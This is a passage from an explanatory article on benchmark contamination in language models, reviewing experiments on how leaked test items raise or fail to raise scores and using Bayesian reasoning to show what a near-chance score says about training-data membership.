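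Wu, Zhang and colleagues ran a related test with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and rewarded answers become more likely. They gave the reward at random, with a probability of one half. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose noticeably for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not for Llama. On the new arithmetic problems, random rewards did not reliably improve Qwen's performance, while correct rewards improved it steadily. The researchers conclude that the random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers.

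This comparison is imperfect because arithmetic differs from competition maths in more than training exposure. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) provides a closer comparison using LiveMathBench, a newer maths benchmark. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy there only slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The paper attributes these gains to better-structured solutions and other abilities the model already had, not to memorised answers.

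Researchers should also fine-tune on training sets of several sizes, because elicitation usually needs much less data than teaching. Donoway and colleagues measure the difference with excess description length. Let *ℓ*ᵢ be the model's loss on the *i*th training label just before it trains on that item, and *L*_test the final model's average loss on test items. In bits, the loss is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The measure is then

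EDL = Σᵢ (*ℓ*ᵢ − *L*_test), with *i* running from 1 to *n*.

Suppose two models start with a loss of 1 bit per label, the same as guessing on a two-choice task, and both end at 0.3 bits after 2,000 items. The first drops to 0.3 after ten items, so its loss above 0.3 adds up to 10 × 0.7, or 7 bits. The second improves at a constant rate throughout, so its loss above 0.3 adds up to about 700 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the second had to absorb about a hundred times as much information from the training set.

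*Bits That Count* reports that, in real models, elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to reach a similar level. In many cases, a single example produced a large part of the possible gain. Researchers can also limit how many weights they train. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between the base model and a fully fine-tuned one.

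Part of an early rise may come only from learning the format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring the loss on the answer tokens alone. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four maths datasets, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on which dataset was used. Training sets of different sizes should therefore all come from the same source, with several random draws at each size.

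The made-up team could reasonably use training sets of 10, 50, 200, 1,000 and 2,000 items. A slow rise in accuracy as the sets grew would suggest that the copy learned most of the task from the training set. If the copy reached 80% after ten items, the base model probably already had the ability or the answers, but the team could not tell which from the learning curve.

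## Why a dataset seen in training can still score near chance

Premise 2 of the check is that training on a dataset would have raised the base model's score on it above chance. Nobody can test this on a finished model whose training data are secret, but researchers can test it on models they train themselves. In a controlled contamination experiment, they put a known number of copies of some test items into the training text, leave similar items out, and compare the model's accuracy on the two groups. In these experiments, the premise holds only in some conditions.

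### How many copies it takes

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. They removed near-duplicates and kept 10,000 questions out of the training data. They inserted other groups of questions, with the correct answers, at random places in that data, repeating each question 4, 12, 32 or 144 times depending on its group. The models had up to 1.6 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which the Chinchilla scaling law gives as the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. The researchers tested the models zero-shot and took the option with the highest probability as the answer.

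| Parameters | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

Guessing would score about 37% on this mix of benchmarks, so the smallest model was only about 5 points better than a guesser on unseen questions. Four copies still raised its accuracy by 6 points. In the 774-million-parameter model, four copies added almost 16 points, so it correctly answered about 31% of the questions it would otherwise have missed. At the same rate, a model that could only guess on a two-choice test would score about 65% after four copies, which the team in the made-up case would have noticed.

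This supports premise 2 well, at least for models trained on this much text. Model size also matters, since four copies added 5 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest when all the models trained on the same 7 billion tokens.

The effect of a single copy is harder to detect. In preliminary tests, Bordt and colleagues often found differences of only one or two points, within their margin of error. Wei, Godbole and colleagues found clearer effects with larger models in *Hubble* (2025). They removed text that matched their test items from the training data, then randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy raised accuracy on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and on the commonsense benchmarks HellaSwag and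 PIQA.

A small model must see a test set many times before it can write out a long answer from memory. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, using a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies. Each copy contained the 5,000 problems with full worked solutions. With up to about ten copies, accuracy stayed near that of a model trained without the test set, and at around 100 copies it jumped to the maximum.

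Ten copies of the test set are a substantial leak for models this small. One copy has about 1.4 million tokens, and the models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so ten copies made up about 2% of the smallest model's training data and 0.2% of the largest model's. Four copies of 10,000 of the multiple-choice questions would make up only about 0.013% of the 774-million-parameter model's training data. To choose the right option, a model only has to give it a slightly higher probability than the others, whereas to write out a memorised solution it may have to get hundreds of tokens right in a row.

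### Dilution and forgetting

Most current models train on far more text per parameter than those in the table. Bordt and colleagues put OLMo-7B at 17.5 times the Chinchilla amount and Llama 3 70B at more than ten times. The additional text weakens the effect of a leak. Twelve copies of each leaked question, spread through the training data, raised a 124-million-parameter model's accuracy by 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount, but made no measurable difference at 15 times the Chinchilla amount. The second result is a direct counterexample to premise 2, because the model had trained on every leaked question twelve times, with its answer and in the format of the test.

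To see how the effect disappears, the researchers put all the copies into one early stretch of training. The model's advantage on the leaked questions peaked at the end of that stretch, then shrank through forgetting as training continued on other text. After another 2.5 billion tokens, one Chinchilla amount for this model, the advantage remained on every group of leaked questions. After five such amounts, it was gone even on questions that had appeared 144 times. New text contributed to the forgetting, since part of the advantage remained when the model instead kept training on the same 100 million tokens.

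Larger models forget as well. Bordt and colleagues trained a partly trained version of OLMo-7B on four copies of four benchmarks, which raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. After they continued with ordinary data for 13% of the remaining training, 87% of the gain had disappeared. Accuracy on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy was no longer significantly higher than before the model was trained on the benchmarks, while about 2 points of the gain remained on HellaSwag and PIQA. OLMo-1B lost 96% of a 15-point gain in 1% of its remaining training.

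Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the contamination experiment with less compute by building ten experiments into one training run. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the 210 billion training tokens. To check whether the experiments affected each other's results, the researchers continued training an existing model on the data from one experiment at a time and measured the outcomes of the others. They found no sign of interference, though this check was unsuitable for one of the ten.

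In one experiment, the main model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. Including four copies of the test questions in the training data raised its accuracy by about 1 point, and including 144 copies raised it by 19. A 1-point gain would be too small to detect on a test of 1,000 two-choice items, where the margin of error is about 3 points either side. The effect grew with model size across four models, from 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

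The timing of the copies can matter as much as their number. Wei and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter models on the inserted texts only during certain parts of training. The model trained on them only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end, while the one trained on them only in the last quarter had memorised more than a model trained on them throughout. Bordt and colleagues also found the weakest effect for early copies, but in their models the strongest effect came from copies spread evenly through training. Their comparison was different, because they sorted randomly scattered copies by average position, whereas Wei and colleagues put all the copies into one period.

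Part of the explanation lies in weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Let *γ*ᵢ be the learning rate at step *i*, which controls the size of the update, and *λ* the strength of the decay. The fraction of an update made at step *s* that directly remains in the weights at step *T* is

*w* = ∏ᵢ (1 − *γ*ᵢ*λ*), with *i* running from *s* + 1 to *T*.

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, for example, each step removes 0.003% of the earlier update, and about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues found in experiments that models forgot leaked questions faster than this calculation implies. They then applied the calculation to large training runs and estimated that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. They call this a heuristic, and it assumes a weight decay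 of 0.1 for the Llama model. Early data can also have a lasting indirect influence by changing the course of later training.

### When the test differs from the leaked copy

Leaked questions can also fail to help when the test presents them in a different format. Each WinoGrande item is a sentence with a gap and two possible words to fill it. Wei and colleagues inserted some items into the training data as complete sentences with the right word filled in, and others as multiple-choice questions followed by the answer. They tested the multiple-choice items by comparing the model's probabilities for the two completed sentences. Accuracy on these items was lower than on items the model had never seen, and it could fall further as the number of copies rose.

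WinoGrande items also come in pairs that are almost identical but have opposite answers. For example, one item might be "The vase did not fit in the box because the ___ was too big", and its partner the same sentence ending in "too small". The researchers inserted only one item from each pair, and the models did worse on the missing partners than on unrelated unseen items, probably because a model that has memorised "vase" for the first sentence tends to repeat it for the second. If one item of every pair leaked into a real model's training data, losses on the partners could cancel out gains on the leaked items, leaving the average near 50%.

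Training on reworded questions can also leave a model near chance on the originals. Wei and colleagues trained two further models on paraphrases of MMLU questions, with a different paraphrase for each repetition. Both scored no better than guessing on the original questions. However, the clean models trained on the same amount of text could barely do the task, scoring only 24.9% and 28.0% on MMLU.

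Schaeffer and colleagues tested the reverse case, training models on the original problems and testing them on new versions. Some versions changed only the wording and others only the numbers. Accuracy never exceeded 0.04%, or two problems in 5,000, even for models trained on 316 copies of the originals. The reworded problems had the same answers as the originals, so these models had memorised the solutions but could not connect them to the reworded questions.

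More capable models seem better at connecting a benchmark question to a differently worded version seen in training. Bordt and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters gained more than 20 points on a benchmark after training on reworded versions of its questions. They decided not to test rewording themselves because they would probably have underestimated its effect by using small models. Schaeffer and colleagues cite another study in which training on translated benchmarks improved scores on the English originals.

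These results matter for the Llama case because Wen and colleagues turned two benchmarks into true-or-false judgements. A 70-billion-parameter model is much more likely to recognise a reformatted question than the models in these experiments. But the WinoGrande result shows that exposure to a dataset in one format can leave the score in another format unchanged or even reduce it, so researchers can't assume that a leaked dataset will still raise scores after it is reformatted.

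Training on part of a benchmark usually doesn't improve a model's score on the rest. Bordt and colleagues trained one model until it got over 97% of its leaked questions right. On 10,000 unseen questions from the same benchmarks, it scored 42.2%, compared with 41.9% for a clean model. The contaminated Hubble models were trained on items from the training sets of PIQA and WinoGrande, but with five solved examples in the prompt, the 1-billion-parameter models scored within a point of the clean ones on those benchmarks. A near-chance score on a test set is therefore very weak evidence that the dataset's training set was absent.

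There are exceptions where items overlap. On ELLie, a test of sentences with missing words, the clean Hubble models scored near zero, while the contaminated ones scored over 50% even on items that the researchers had left out of training. Many ELLie items share their first sentence with inserted ones. Bordt and Pawelczyk likewise found that training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They suspect this happened because the two sets contain similar questions.

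### Answers that the prompt does not bring out

A model can also store information that a particular question does not retrieve. Wei and colleagues inserted biographies of invented people into training data, each with details such as a birthplace, a university, an email address and a long identification code. With 16 copies of each biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied missing details almost perfectly when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but accuracy fell sharply when the prompt gave only the name. The models could produce the identification code after the full preceding text, but given only the name, they continued with a generic statement.

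Accuracy can also depend on the direction of the question. The same researchers inserted chats in which one speaker, identified by a username, talked in line with a short personal description. The descriptions were not in the training data. When the models had to pick the right description for a username from ten options, they did little better than guessing. When they had to pick the username for a description, their best accuracy was 34%, for chats with 64 copies, while guessing would give 10%. Anyone who asked only the first kind of question might have concluded that the model had never seen the chats.

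Varied wording in training can make information easier to recall. When trained on many paraphrases of the biographies, the 8-billion-parameter model answered better from the name alone than when trained on exact copies, provided there were many repetitions. When the prompt contained almost the whole biography, the model trained on paraphrases did worse, at 89% compared with 100%. A fact that many web pages describe in different words may therefore be easier to recall than a test item that many pages copy exactly.

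A model can train on many paraphrases of a text and still answer most questions about it incorrectly. In another of their ten experiments, Bordt and Pawelczyk took four texts about fictional subjects and had a language model write 10,000 paraphrases of each. Every 1,000 training steps, a program measured the probability that the model being trained assigned to the correct answers to a set of questions, then adjusted the number of paraphrases in the next steps. By the end, the model had trained on about 26 million tokens of this material but answered only 25% of the questions correctly, partly because the program reduced the number of paraphrases whenever the model exceeded a modest target.

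Questions that combine two facts are harder still. Dai and colleagues found that their base models could recall few of the facts in two scientific databases, then fine-tuned the models until they could recall at least 97% when asked directly. One model learned, for example, that the protein IGFBP3 is found in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The researchers then asked which drug targets proteins found in embryos. Across six models and both databases, accuracy on these two-step questions was only 5% to 18%.

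The models still contained the facts. When Dai and colleagues copied a model's internal representation of the question's subject from one layer to another, which added no information, accuracy rose to between 18% and 54%. Their explanation is that fine-tuning can store a fact in layers that work for direct recall but don't feed into the layers that combine facts. These percentages are for the most effective layers, so they show how much is recoverable at best. The models also learned these facts in fine-tuning, and pretraining may store facts in a more usable form. Still, a model that had memorised every fact the answers depend on could score low on a dataset of multi-step questions.

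A leak can also show up in a model's loss, which measures how improbable it finds a text, well before it affects the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues described the loss on the MATH test set as

*L* = *E* + *C*₀ · *C*^(−*α*),

where *C* is the computing power used in training, *C*₀ and *α* are fitted constants, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. For models trained on clean data, the estimate of *E* was 3.594. Almost every model trained on even one copy of the test set already had a lower loss than this. If the formula holds beyond the models tested, no amount of clean training would have matched them. Their written answers were still no better than those of clean models, so accuracy completely missed a leak that was plain in the loss. Some membership tests therefore use loss instead of accuracy, though a single copy in a much larger training set can be hard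 to detect even this way.

### How answer length and scoring can hide a leak

For written answers, small errors in recall build up with length. If the loss on token *t* is *ℓ*ₜ, in natural logarithms, the probability of reproducing a solution of *T* tokens exactly is

*P*(*T*) = exp(−Σₜ *ℓ*ₜ), with *t* running from 1 to *T*.

An average loss of 0.01 per token means the model gives each correct token a probability of about 99%. The chance of sampling the whole solution without an error is 37% for 100 tokens but 2% for 400. In the MATH experiments, accuracy fell as solutions got longer.

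Sampling at a high temperature can hide memorisation. At a temperature of zero, the model always writes the most probable next token. At higher temperatures, it chooses less probable tokens more often, and one wrong token can lead it away from the memorised solution. Schaeffer and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved accuracy in models trained on few copies of the test set, but cut it by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated ones. With 1,000 copies, accuracy fell to the level of models that had not been trained on the test set. Researchers who score written answers should therefore include a run at temperature zero, or they may miss memorised answers.

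A faulty scoring program can also hide memorised answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran MATH's own reference solutions through EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used evaluation program, and the solutions scored only about 70%. The program removed a formatting command that it later needed to find the answer. The researchers helped correct the error. Scoring the reference solutions before testing any model is an easy way to find such faults.

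### What fine-tuning does to a leaked test set

The MATH experiments suggest that fine-tuning on a benchmark's training set can erase memorised test answers rather than bring them out. Fine-tuning lowered the loss on the test solutions for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test set, but raised it for those that had seen more.

To find out what had changed, Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the loss on versions of the problems that no model had seen, with the numbers changed. Fine-tuning lowered this loss in 14 of 17 cases. The models had become better at predicting solutions to new problems while forgetting some of what they had memorised about the old ones. In heavily contaminated models, the forgetting outweighed the improvement.

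These results all concern loss, and the effect on accuracy could differ. Kocyigit and Yildirim found that fine-tuning could widen the gap in accuracy between contaminated and clean models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the earlier work added the test items by continuing to train an existing model, whereas they mixed the items into pretraining from the start. Fine-tuning may have a different effect when the leak comes late in training, when less has been forgotten, than when it is spread throughout.

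For the made-up team, a drop in accuracy after fine-tuning would be more informative than a gain. It might mean that fine-tuning had overwritten memorised answers, though poor fine-tuning could also cause a drop.

### Exposure to questions without answers

All the leaks described so far included the answers, except for the personal descriptions in the chats. If only the questions leak, there is even less reason to expect a high score. Jiang and colleagues compared the two kinds of leak in a 2024 experiment and, according to Schaeffer and colleagues' summary, found significant gains when the training data included the answers.

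Dubey measured the effect of question text more directly. Some benchmarks publish their test texts without labels, and RAFT's creators encouraged researchers to train on them. Training on such texts gave BERT and GPT-2 no measurable advantage on average over training on other texts from the same source. The difference was below 1 point on each of the 25 tasks, slightly positive on 12 and slightly negative on 13, so large gains and losses were not canceling out in the average. Training on the texts twice gave no advantage either.

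Another of Dubey's experiments was closer to the check on a base model. Dubey gave Mistral 7B extra training on complete prompts, which contained the instructions and test texts but not the answers, then had it answer the same prompts without any fine-tuning. Dubey again found no evidence that seeing the test texts inflated accuracy.

Dubey added the texts at the end of training, so the models had no time to forget them. A leak of bare questions earlier in pretraining should therefore affect accuracy even less. The experiments covered only text classification, though, and the main ones added at most a few hundred texts at a time. Within those limits, they suggest that a low score is almost no evidence about whether a model has read the questions. A team that uses "uncontaminated" to mean that no question appeared in the training data can't support that claim with a low score.

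### From small models to large ones

The check is most reliable when the model is large, the leaked copies would have been numerous or seen late in training, and the test repeats their wording and format. The results may not carry over to the largest current models, because none of the models in these contamination experiments had more than 8 billion parameters. Bordt and colleagues state that larger ones would need further experiments.

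Larger models memorise more from the same number of copies, but they also tend to train on more text, which dilutes a leak. The ratio of training text to model size gives a rough idea of the balance between these effects. If the Llama 3 models each trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the 405-billion-parameter model trained on about twice the Chinchilla amount, the 70-billion model on about 11 times and the 8-billion model on about 94 times. The largest is closest to the conditions in which a few copies clearly raised accuracy. The smallest trained on far more text for its size than the Hubble models, which had at most about 22 times the Chinchilla amount. Wen and colleagues used the 8-billion model for GSM8K, so dilution is a particular concern for that score.

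Forgetting may also take longer in large models. OLMo-7B needed about 5.9 times as many tokens as OLMo-1B to forget a similar share of the leaked questions, which matches the ratio of their sizes. The 7B model lost 87% of its gain over roughly 100 billion tokens. If the same proportion held, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 1 trillion tokens, or 7% of a 15-trillion-token training run. Four copies of a dataset would then leave little trace in the score if they appeared in the first half of the run, but might still be visible if they appeared near the end. This extrapolation is based on only two models.

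According to Bordt and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 estimated that contamination might have raised scores by up to 8 points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag. These estimates are based on overlap between the benchmarks and the training data, not on an experiment, and questions that overlap with web text may be easier for other reasons. Both benchmarks are also popular, and many websites have probably copied them. A little-known dataset that someone posted once would probably have had a much smaller effect.

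The problems with rewording may be less severe in larger models than in the small ones, given that the 13-billion-parameter model gained a lot from reworded questions. But size doesn't solve every retrieval problem. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, models with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters recalled nearly all the new facts and still failed most two-step questions.

Bordt and colleagues and Wei and colleagues tested leaked multiple-choice questions zero-shot, whereas the usual check uses a few-shot prompt. Solved examples could help a model show what it has memorised by making the task clear. They could also interfere, because each leaked question in these experiments was a separate document, while a few-shot prompt puts several other questions before the one being tested.

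## How much a near-chance score should change one's belief

A near-chance score is evidence that a dataset was absent from a base model's training data, because some leaks would raise the score well above chance. The more often a leak would leave the score near chance, the weaker this evidence is. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how to account for this.

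### A worked example

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 datasets, 300 were in a base model's training data and 700 were not. The few-shot check gives a near-chance score for 95% of the absent datasets (665) and 5% of the present ones (15). Of these 680 near-chance scores, 15 (2.2%) come from datasets the model was trained on. A near-chance score therefore lowers the probability that any one of these datasets was in the training data from 30% to about 2%.

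Now suppose that 60% of the present datasets give a near-chance score. Those 180 datasets account for 21% of the 845 near-chance scores, so a near-chance score now only lowers the probability that the model trained on the dataset from 30% to 21%.

These inputs are illustrative, not estimates. As a formula, the calculation is

*P*(present | low) = *P*(present) · *P*(low | present) / [*P*(present) · *P*(low | present) + *P*(absent) · *P*(low | absent)],

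where "low" means a near-chance score and the bar means "given". The 30% is the prior, the probability before the test, and the result is the posterior. *P*(low | present) is the miss rate, the probability that the check misses a dataset the model did train on.

A near-chance score multiplies the odds that the dataset was absent by the ratio *P*(low | absent) / *P*(low | present). Those odds start at 7 to 3. The ratio is 19 if the miss rate, *P*(low | present), is 5%, but only 1.6 if it is 60%. The ratio can even fall below 1, because training on WinoGrande items in one format lowered accuracy on them in another. A low score would then make absence less likely.

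The prior matters as much as the ratio. It should reflect whether the dataset came out before the model's training cutoff, how widely people copied it, and whether the developer filtered out benchmarks. With the same 95% for absent datasets, the posteriors are:

| Prior probability of contamination | Posterior, miss rate 5% | Posterior, miss rate 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (for example, released after the cutoff) | 0.1% | 1.3% |
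| 30% | 2.2% | 21% |
| 80% (for example, online for years with its answers) | 17% | 72% |

### Which exposures the figures describe

The 95% figure for absent datasets fits a model that can only guess, since a 95% interval around its score will include chance about 95% of the time. A 5% miss rate fits a heavy leak, where the model saw many copies of the questions and answers in the test's format, or fewer copies late in training. A 60% miss rate fits a leak of a few copies that looked different from the test or whose effect was diluted by later training.

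Suppose a model that would otherwise guess has seen the dataset in training and is tested on 1,000 two-choice items. Ignoring variation between prompts, the probability that it still scores near chance would be 5% if exposure raised its true accuracy by 5.7 points, and 60% if exposure raised it by 2.7 points. If the gains that Bordt and Pawelczyk measured applied to such a model, this probability would be about 91% for four copies (a gain of 1 point) and almost zero for 144 copies (19 points). With four copies, a near-chance score would lower a 30% prior probability of exposure only to 29%.

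A team doesn't know what kind of leak it might be facing, so it has to average over the possibilities. In the following illustration, the overall miss rate is again about 60%:

| Possibility | Probability before | Probability of a near-chance score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many copies with answers | 6% | 5% | 0.4% |
| A few diluted copies with answers | 15% | 60% | 10.7% |
| Questions without answers | 9% | 95% | 10.1% |
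| Absent | 70% | 95% | 78.8% |

A near-chance score nearly rules out a heavy leak but only modestly changes the probability of a light one. The probability that the model read the questions without answers rises slightly, because a near-chance score is as likely in that case as it is when the dataset was absent.

Treating all near-chance scores alike also discards information. Suppose a model either guesses every answer or has memorised a tenth of them and guesses the rest, which gives it a true accuracy of 55%. A score of exactly 508 out of 1,000 is about 31 times as likely if the model guesses every answer, but a score of 520 is only 2.8 times as likely. With a 30% prior probability of memorisation, the posteriors are 1.4% and 13%, although the intervals for both scores include 50%.

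### How often unseen datasets give near-chance scores

The best-known evidence on *P*(low | absent) is now dated. *Task Contamination* (2023) compared each model's results on datasets released before and after its training data was collected. Models were significantly more likely to beat the baseline of always giving the most common label on the older datasets, with or without examples in the prompt. Newer datasets might have been harder, so the researchers left out tasks known to be difficult for language models, such as GSM8K. They also checked that the accuracy of fine-tuned models on the remaining datasets did not depend on release year.

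Significant successes on the newer datasets were rare. The only one among the 51 cases with no extractable examples was by davinci-001, an early tuned version of GPT-3, on a news sentiment dataset.

The paper's few-shot results for six untuned models (davinci, Fairseq MoE, GPT-J, OPT, BLOOM and LLaMA) also allow a rough comparison between newer datasets and older ones that could have been in the training data. At the usual 95% confidence level, the models failed to beat the baseline in all 31 tests on newer datasets and in 49 of 65 (75%) on older ones. On WiC, a 2019 dataset about word meanings, OPT, BLOOM and LLaMA all scored between 50% and 52%, against a baseline of 50%, though their training data ran to 2021 or 2022.

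If all the older datasets had been in the training data, the miss rate would be 75%, and failing to beat the baseline would lower a 30% prior only to 24%. The true miss rate may well be lower, because some of the older datasets were probably absent. The failures also include scores far below the baseline, such as Fairseq MoE's 1.7% on SST-2, which are not near chance.

These models are weak by current standards. Newer ones such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base do well even on questions they show no sign of having memorised, so for them 95% is too high on an ordinary dataset. It may still be right for a dataset with an unusual labelling rule, or for questions that nobody could answer from general knowledge.

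A lower figure weakens the evidence. Suppose a strong model would score near chance on only 30% of comparable unseen datasets. With a miss rate of 5%, the ratio falls from 19 to 6, and the posterior rises from 2% to 7%. A near-chance score is now surprising whether or not the dataset was present, which makes a faulty prompt a more plausible explanation. If one prompt in five fails completely, regardless of what the model has seen, the two probabilities become

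*P*(low | absent) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.44,

*P*(low | present) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24.

The posterior is then 19%. Checking the prompt on a task the model can do makes this kind of failure less likely, so a near-chance score is more informative.

### Why a high score does not show membership

A high score is strong evidence that a dataset was in the training data only if the model would be unlikely to score that high without having seen it. With the first set of inputs, where a model scores above chance on 5% of absent datasets and 95% of present ones, a high score would raise a 30% prior to 89%. If a strong model instead scores above chance on 70% of absent datasets, the same score raises the prior only to 37%.

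A model can score high on unseen items because it has trained on similar tasks, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues distinguished from contamination. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024), a survey of the assumptions behind detection methods, also notes that a model can have seen a task without having seen the dataset. *Task Contamination* cautions that factors other than contamination can improve performance over time, so comparing release dates can produce false alarms.

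Training on semantic duplicates of some test items, meaning new items with essentially the same content, can also raise scores on other items in the test. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), researchers split MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories, into two halves of 125 items. They wrote four semantic duplicates of each item in one half and replaced 5% of a fine-tuning set with these 500 duplicates. All three models then did significantly better on the other half than after fine-tuning without the duplicates. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because in one comparison it appeared only late in training and came partly from a fall in the accuracy of the model trained without duplicates, from 57.4% to 51.0%.

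### Several models are not several independent tests

If three models all score near chance, multiplying their three ratios assumes that, once we know whether the dataset was present or absent, one model's score gives no information about another's. Under that assumption, a miss rate of 60% would give a combined ratio of about 4, and the posterior would fall from 21% to 10%. With a miss rate of 5%, it would fall to about one in 16,000.

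Related models break this assumption. In *Task Contamination*, Alpaca and Vicuna are both fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, so a pretraining leak that left little trace in LLaMA would probably leave little in the other two. Alpaca's fine-tuning data came from a GPT-3 model and Vicuna's from ChatGPT, which also links them to OpenAI's models. Even unrelated models can all score near chance if they share a poor prompt or a bias towards the same label. In the extreme case where the three scores always agree, the second and third add no evidence and the posterior stays at 21%.

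When two models come from different developers, a dataset can be in one model's training data but not the other's, so a low score from one model is at best indirect evidence about the other. It helps mainly when both developers probably used the same web pages.

Within one family, the largest model usually provides the strongest test if the models have comparable training data and amounts of training. Li and colleagues found that larger models seemed better at exploiting contamination, which implies a lower miss rate. Testing several smaller models with the same prompt adds less evidence.

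### Estimating the miss rate on known members

Researchers can estimate the miss rate by running the check on datasets that they know a model trained on. They need an open-data model, whose corpus they can search, and datasets that resemble the one in question in task, answer format and length. For each dataset, they record how many copies the corpus contains, whether those copies include the correct answers, and when the model trained on them, if the data order is public. They then apply the same prompt, scoring rule and definition of "near chance" to each dataset. The share that score near chance estimates the miss rate. The same procedure with comparable datasets that are absent from the corpus estimates *P*(low | absent).

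A dataset's presence in the training corpus may not raise a model's score, because the copy there may have the wrong answers. *Unsupervised End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue with LLMs* (2024) describes a search for labelled examples of dialogue tasks in the public pretraining data of StarCoder, a model for writing code. One task was act tagging, or labelling what a speaker is doing in each turn, such as making a request. Half of the act-tagging examples found had incorrect labels. A model that memorised them would have gained little on a correctly labelled test.

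A handful of datasets gives only a rough estimate of the miss rate, which is the share of datasets in the training data that score near chance. If three of ten datasets known to be in the training data score near chance, the estimated miss rate is 30%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 11% to 60%. If the prior probability that a dataset was in the training data is 30%, and 95% of absent datasets score near chance, then a near-chance score lowers that probability to 12% at the estimated miss rate, or to between 5% and 21% for miss rates in the interval.

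The open model also has to resemble the model under test. Additional training text dilutes the effect of a leak, so an open model trained on less text per parameter would give too low a miss rate. Calibrating with popular benchmarks would also overestimate the test's power to detect a leak of an obscure dataset, because popular benchmarks are easy to find in a corpus and often appear in many copies.

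The Hubble models avoid some of these difficulties, because Wei and colleagues randomly assigned the number of copies of each item and trained a matching clean model. For this purpose, the clean model should score near chance on the chosen benchmark. On MMLU, the clean 1-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens scored 25.7%, about chance, but the 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.9%. Comparing the smaller pair can therefore show how many copies raise a near-chance score above chance, though the answer may not hold for a model a hundred times larger.

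### Spiking the training data

Developers could make calibration much easier by planting known items in their own models' training data, as Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*. A developer would choose at random which test items to insert a known number of times and which to keep out, so any systematic difference in the model's results on the two groups must come from exposure.

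The proposal's purpose is to correct inflated scores. The spiked items calibrate a predictor that uses the probabilities the model assigns to an item's text to estimate *p*ᵢ, the probability that item *i* was in the training data. A second predictor uses another language model to estimate *q*ᵢ, the probability that the model would have answered correctly without exposure. The corrected accuracy is then

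*Â* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ + (1 − *p*ᵢ)*y*ᵢ],

where *y*ᵢ is 1 if the model answered item *i* correctly and 0 if it did not. For an item that was probably absent, the formula mostly uses the actual answer. For one that was probably present, it mostly uses the estimate of what the model would have done otherwise. A simpler method omits *q*ᵢ and gives less weight to items that were probably present.

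The researchers tested these methods on the 8-billion-parameter Hubble models. They repeatedly drew test sets of 500 items, 30% of them contaminated, and compared each corrected score with the clean model's accuracy on the same items. For MMLU, with contaminated items chosen at random, the typical errors in percentage points were:

| Copies of each contaminated item | No correction | Less weight on likely members | Both predictors |
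|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 64 or 256 | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |

Correction helped little when each item appeared only once, because the predictor could barely tell those items from unseen ones, but the inflation was also small. Correction was harder when the leaked items were difficult. With heavy duplication of hard MMLU items, the error was 29.2 points without correction and still 15.4 points with both predictors.

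Ten spiked items were enough to calibrate the membership predictor, because the calibration curve has only two parameters. Estimating *q*ᵢ took several hundred spiked items. A predictor calibrated on one dataset often worked on others, and at high levels of contamination, ordinary Wikipedia passages could replace test items. Developers might therefore not need to spike every benchmark.

An auditor could also use spiked items to test the few-shot check, by running the team's prompt on items the model had seen 0, 1, 4 or 16 times and measuring how much accuracy rose at each number of copies. This would give the check's miss rates for the actual model rather than a smaller one. Ten items would be far too few, since measuring a difference of a few points in accuracy requires hundreds or thousands.

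The method depends on developers' cooperation. Wei, Li and colleagues suggest that developers could release the spiked items to auditors, as a compromise between full access to the training process and none. They tested the method only with exact copies, and paraphrased leaks might have different effects.

### Presence and inflation

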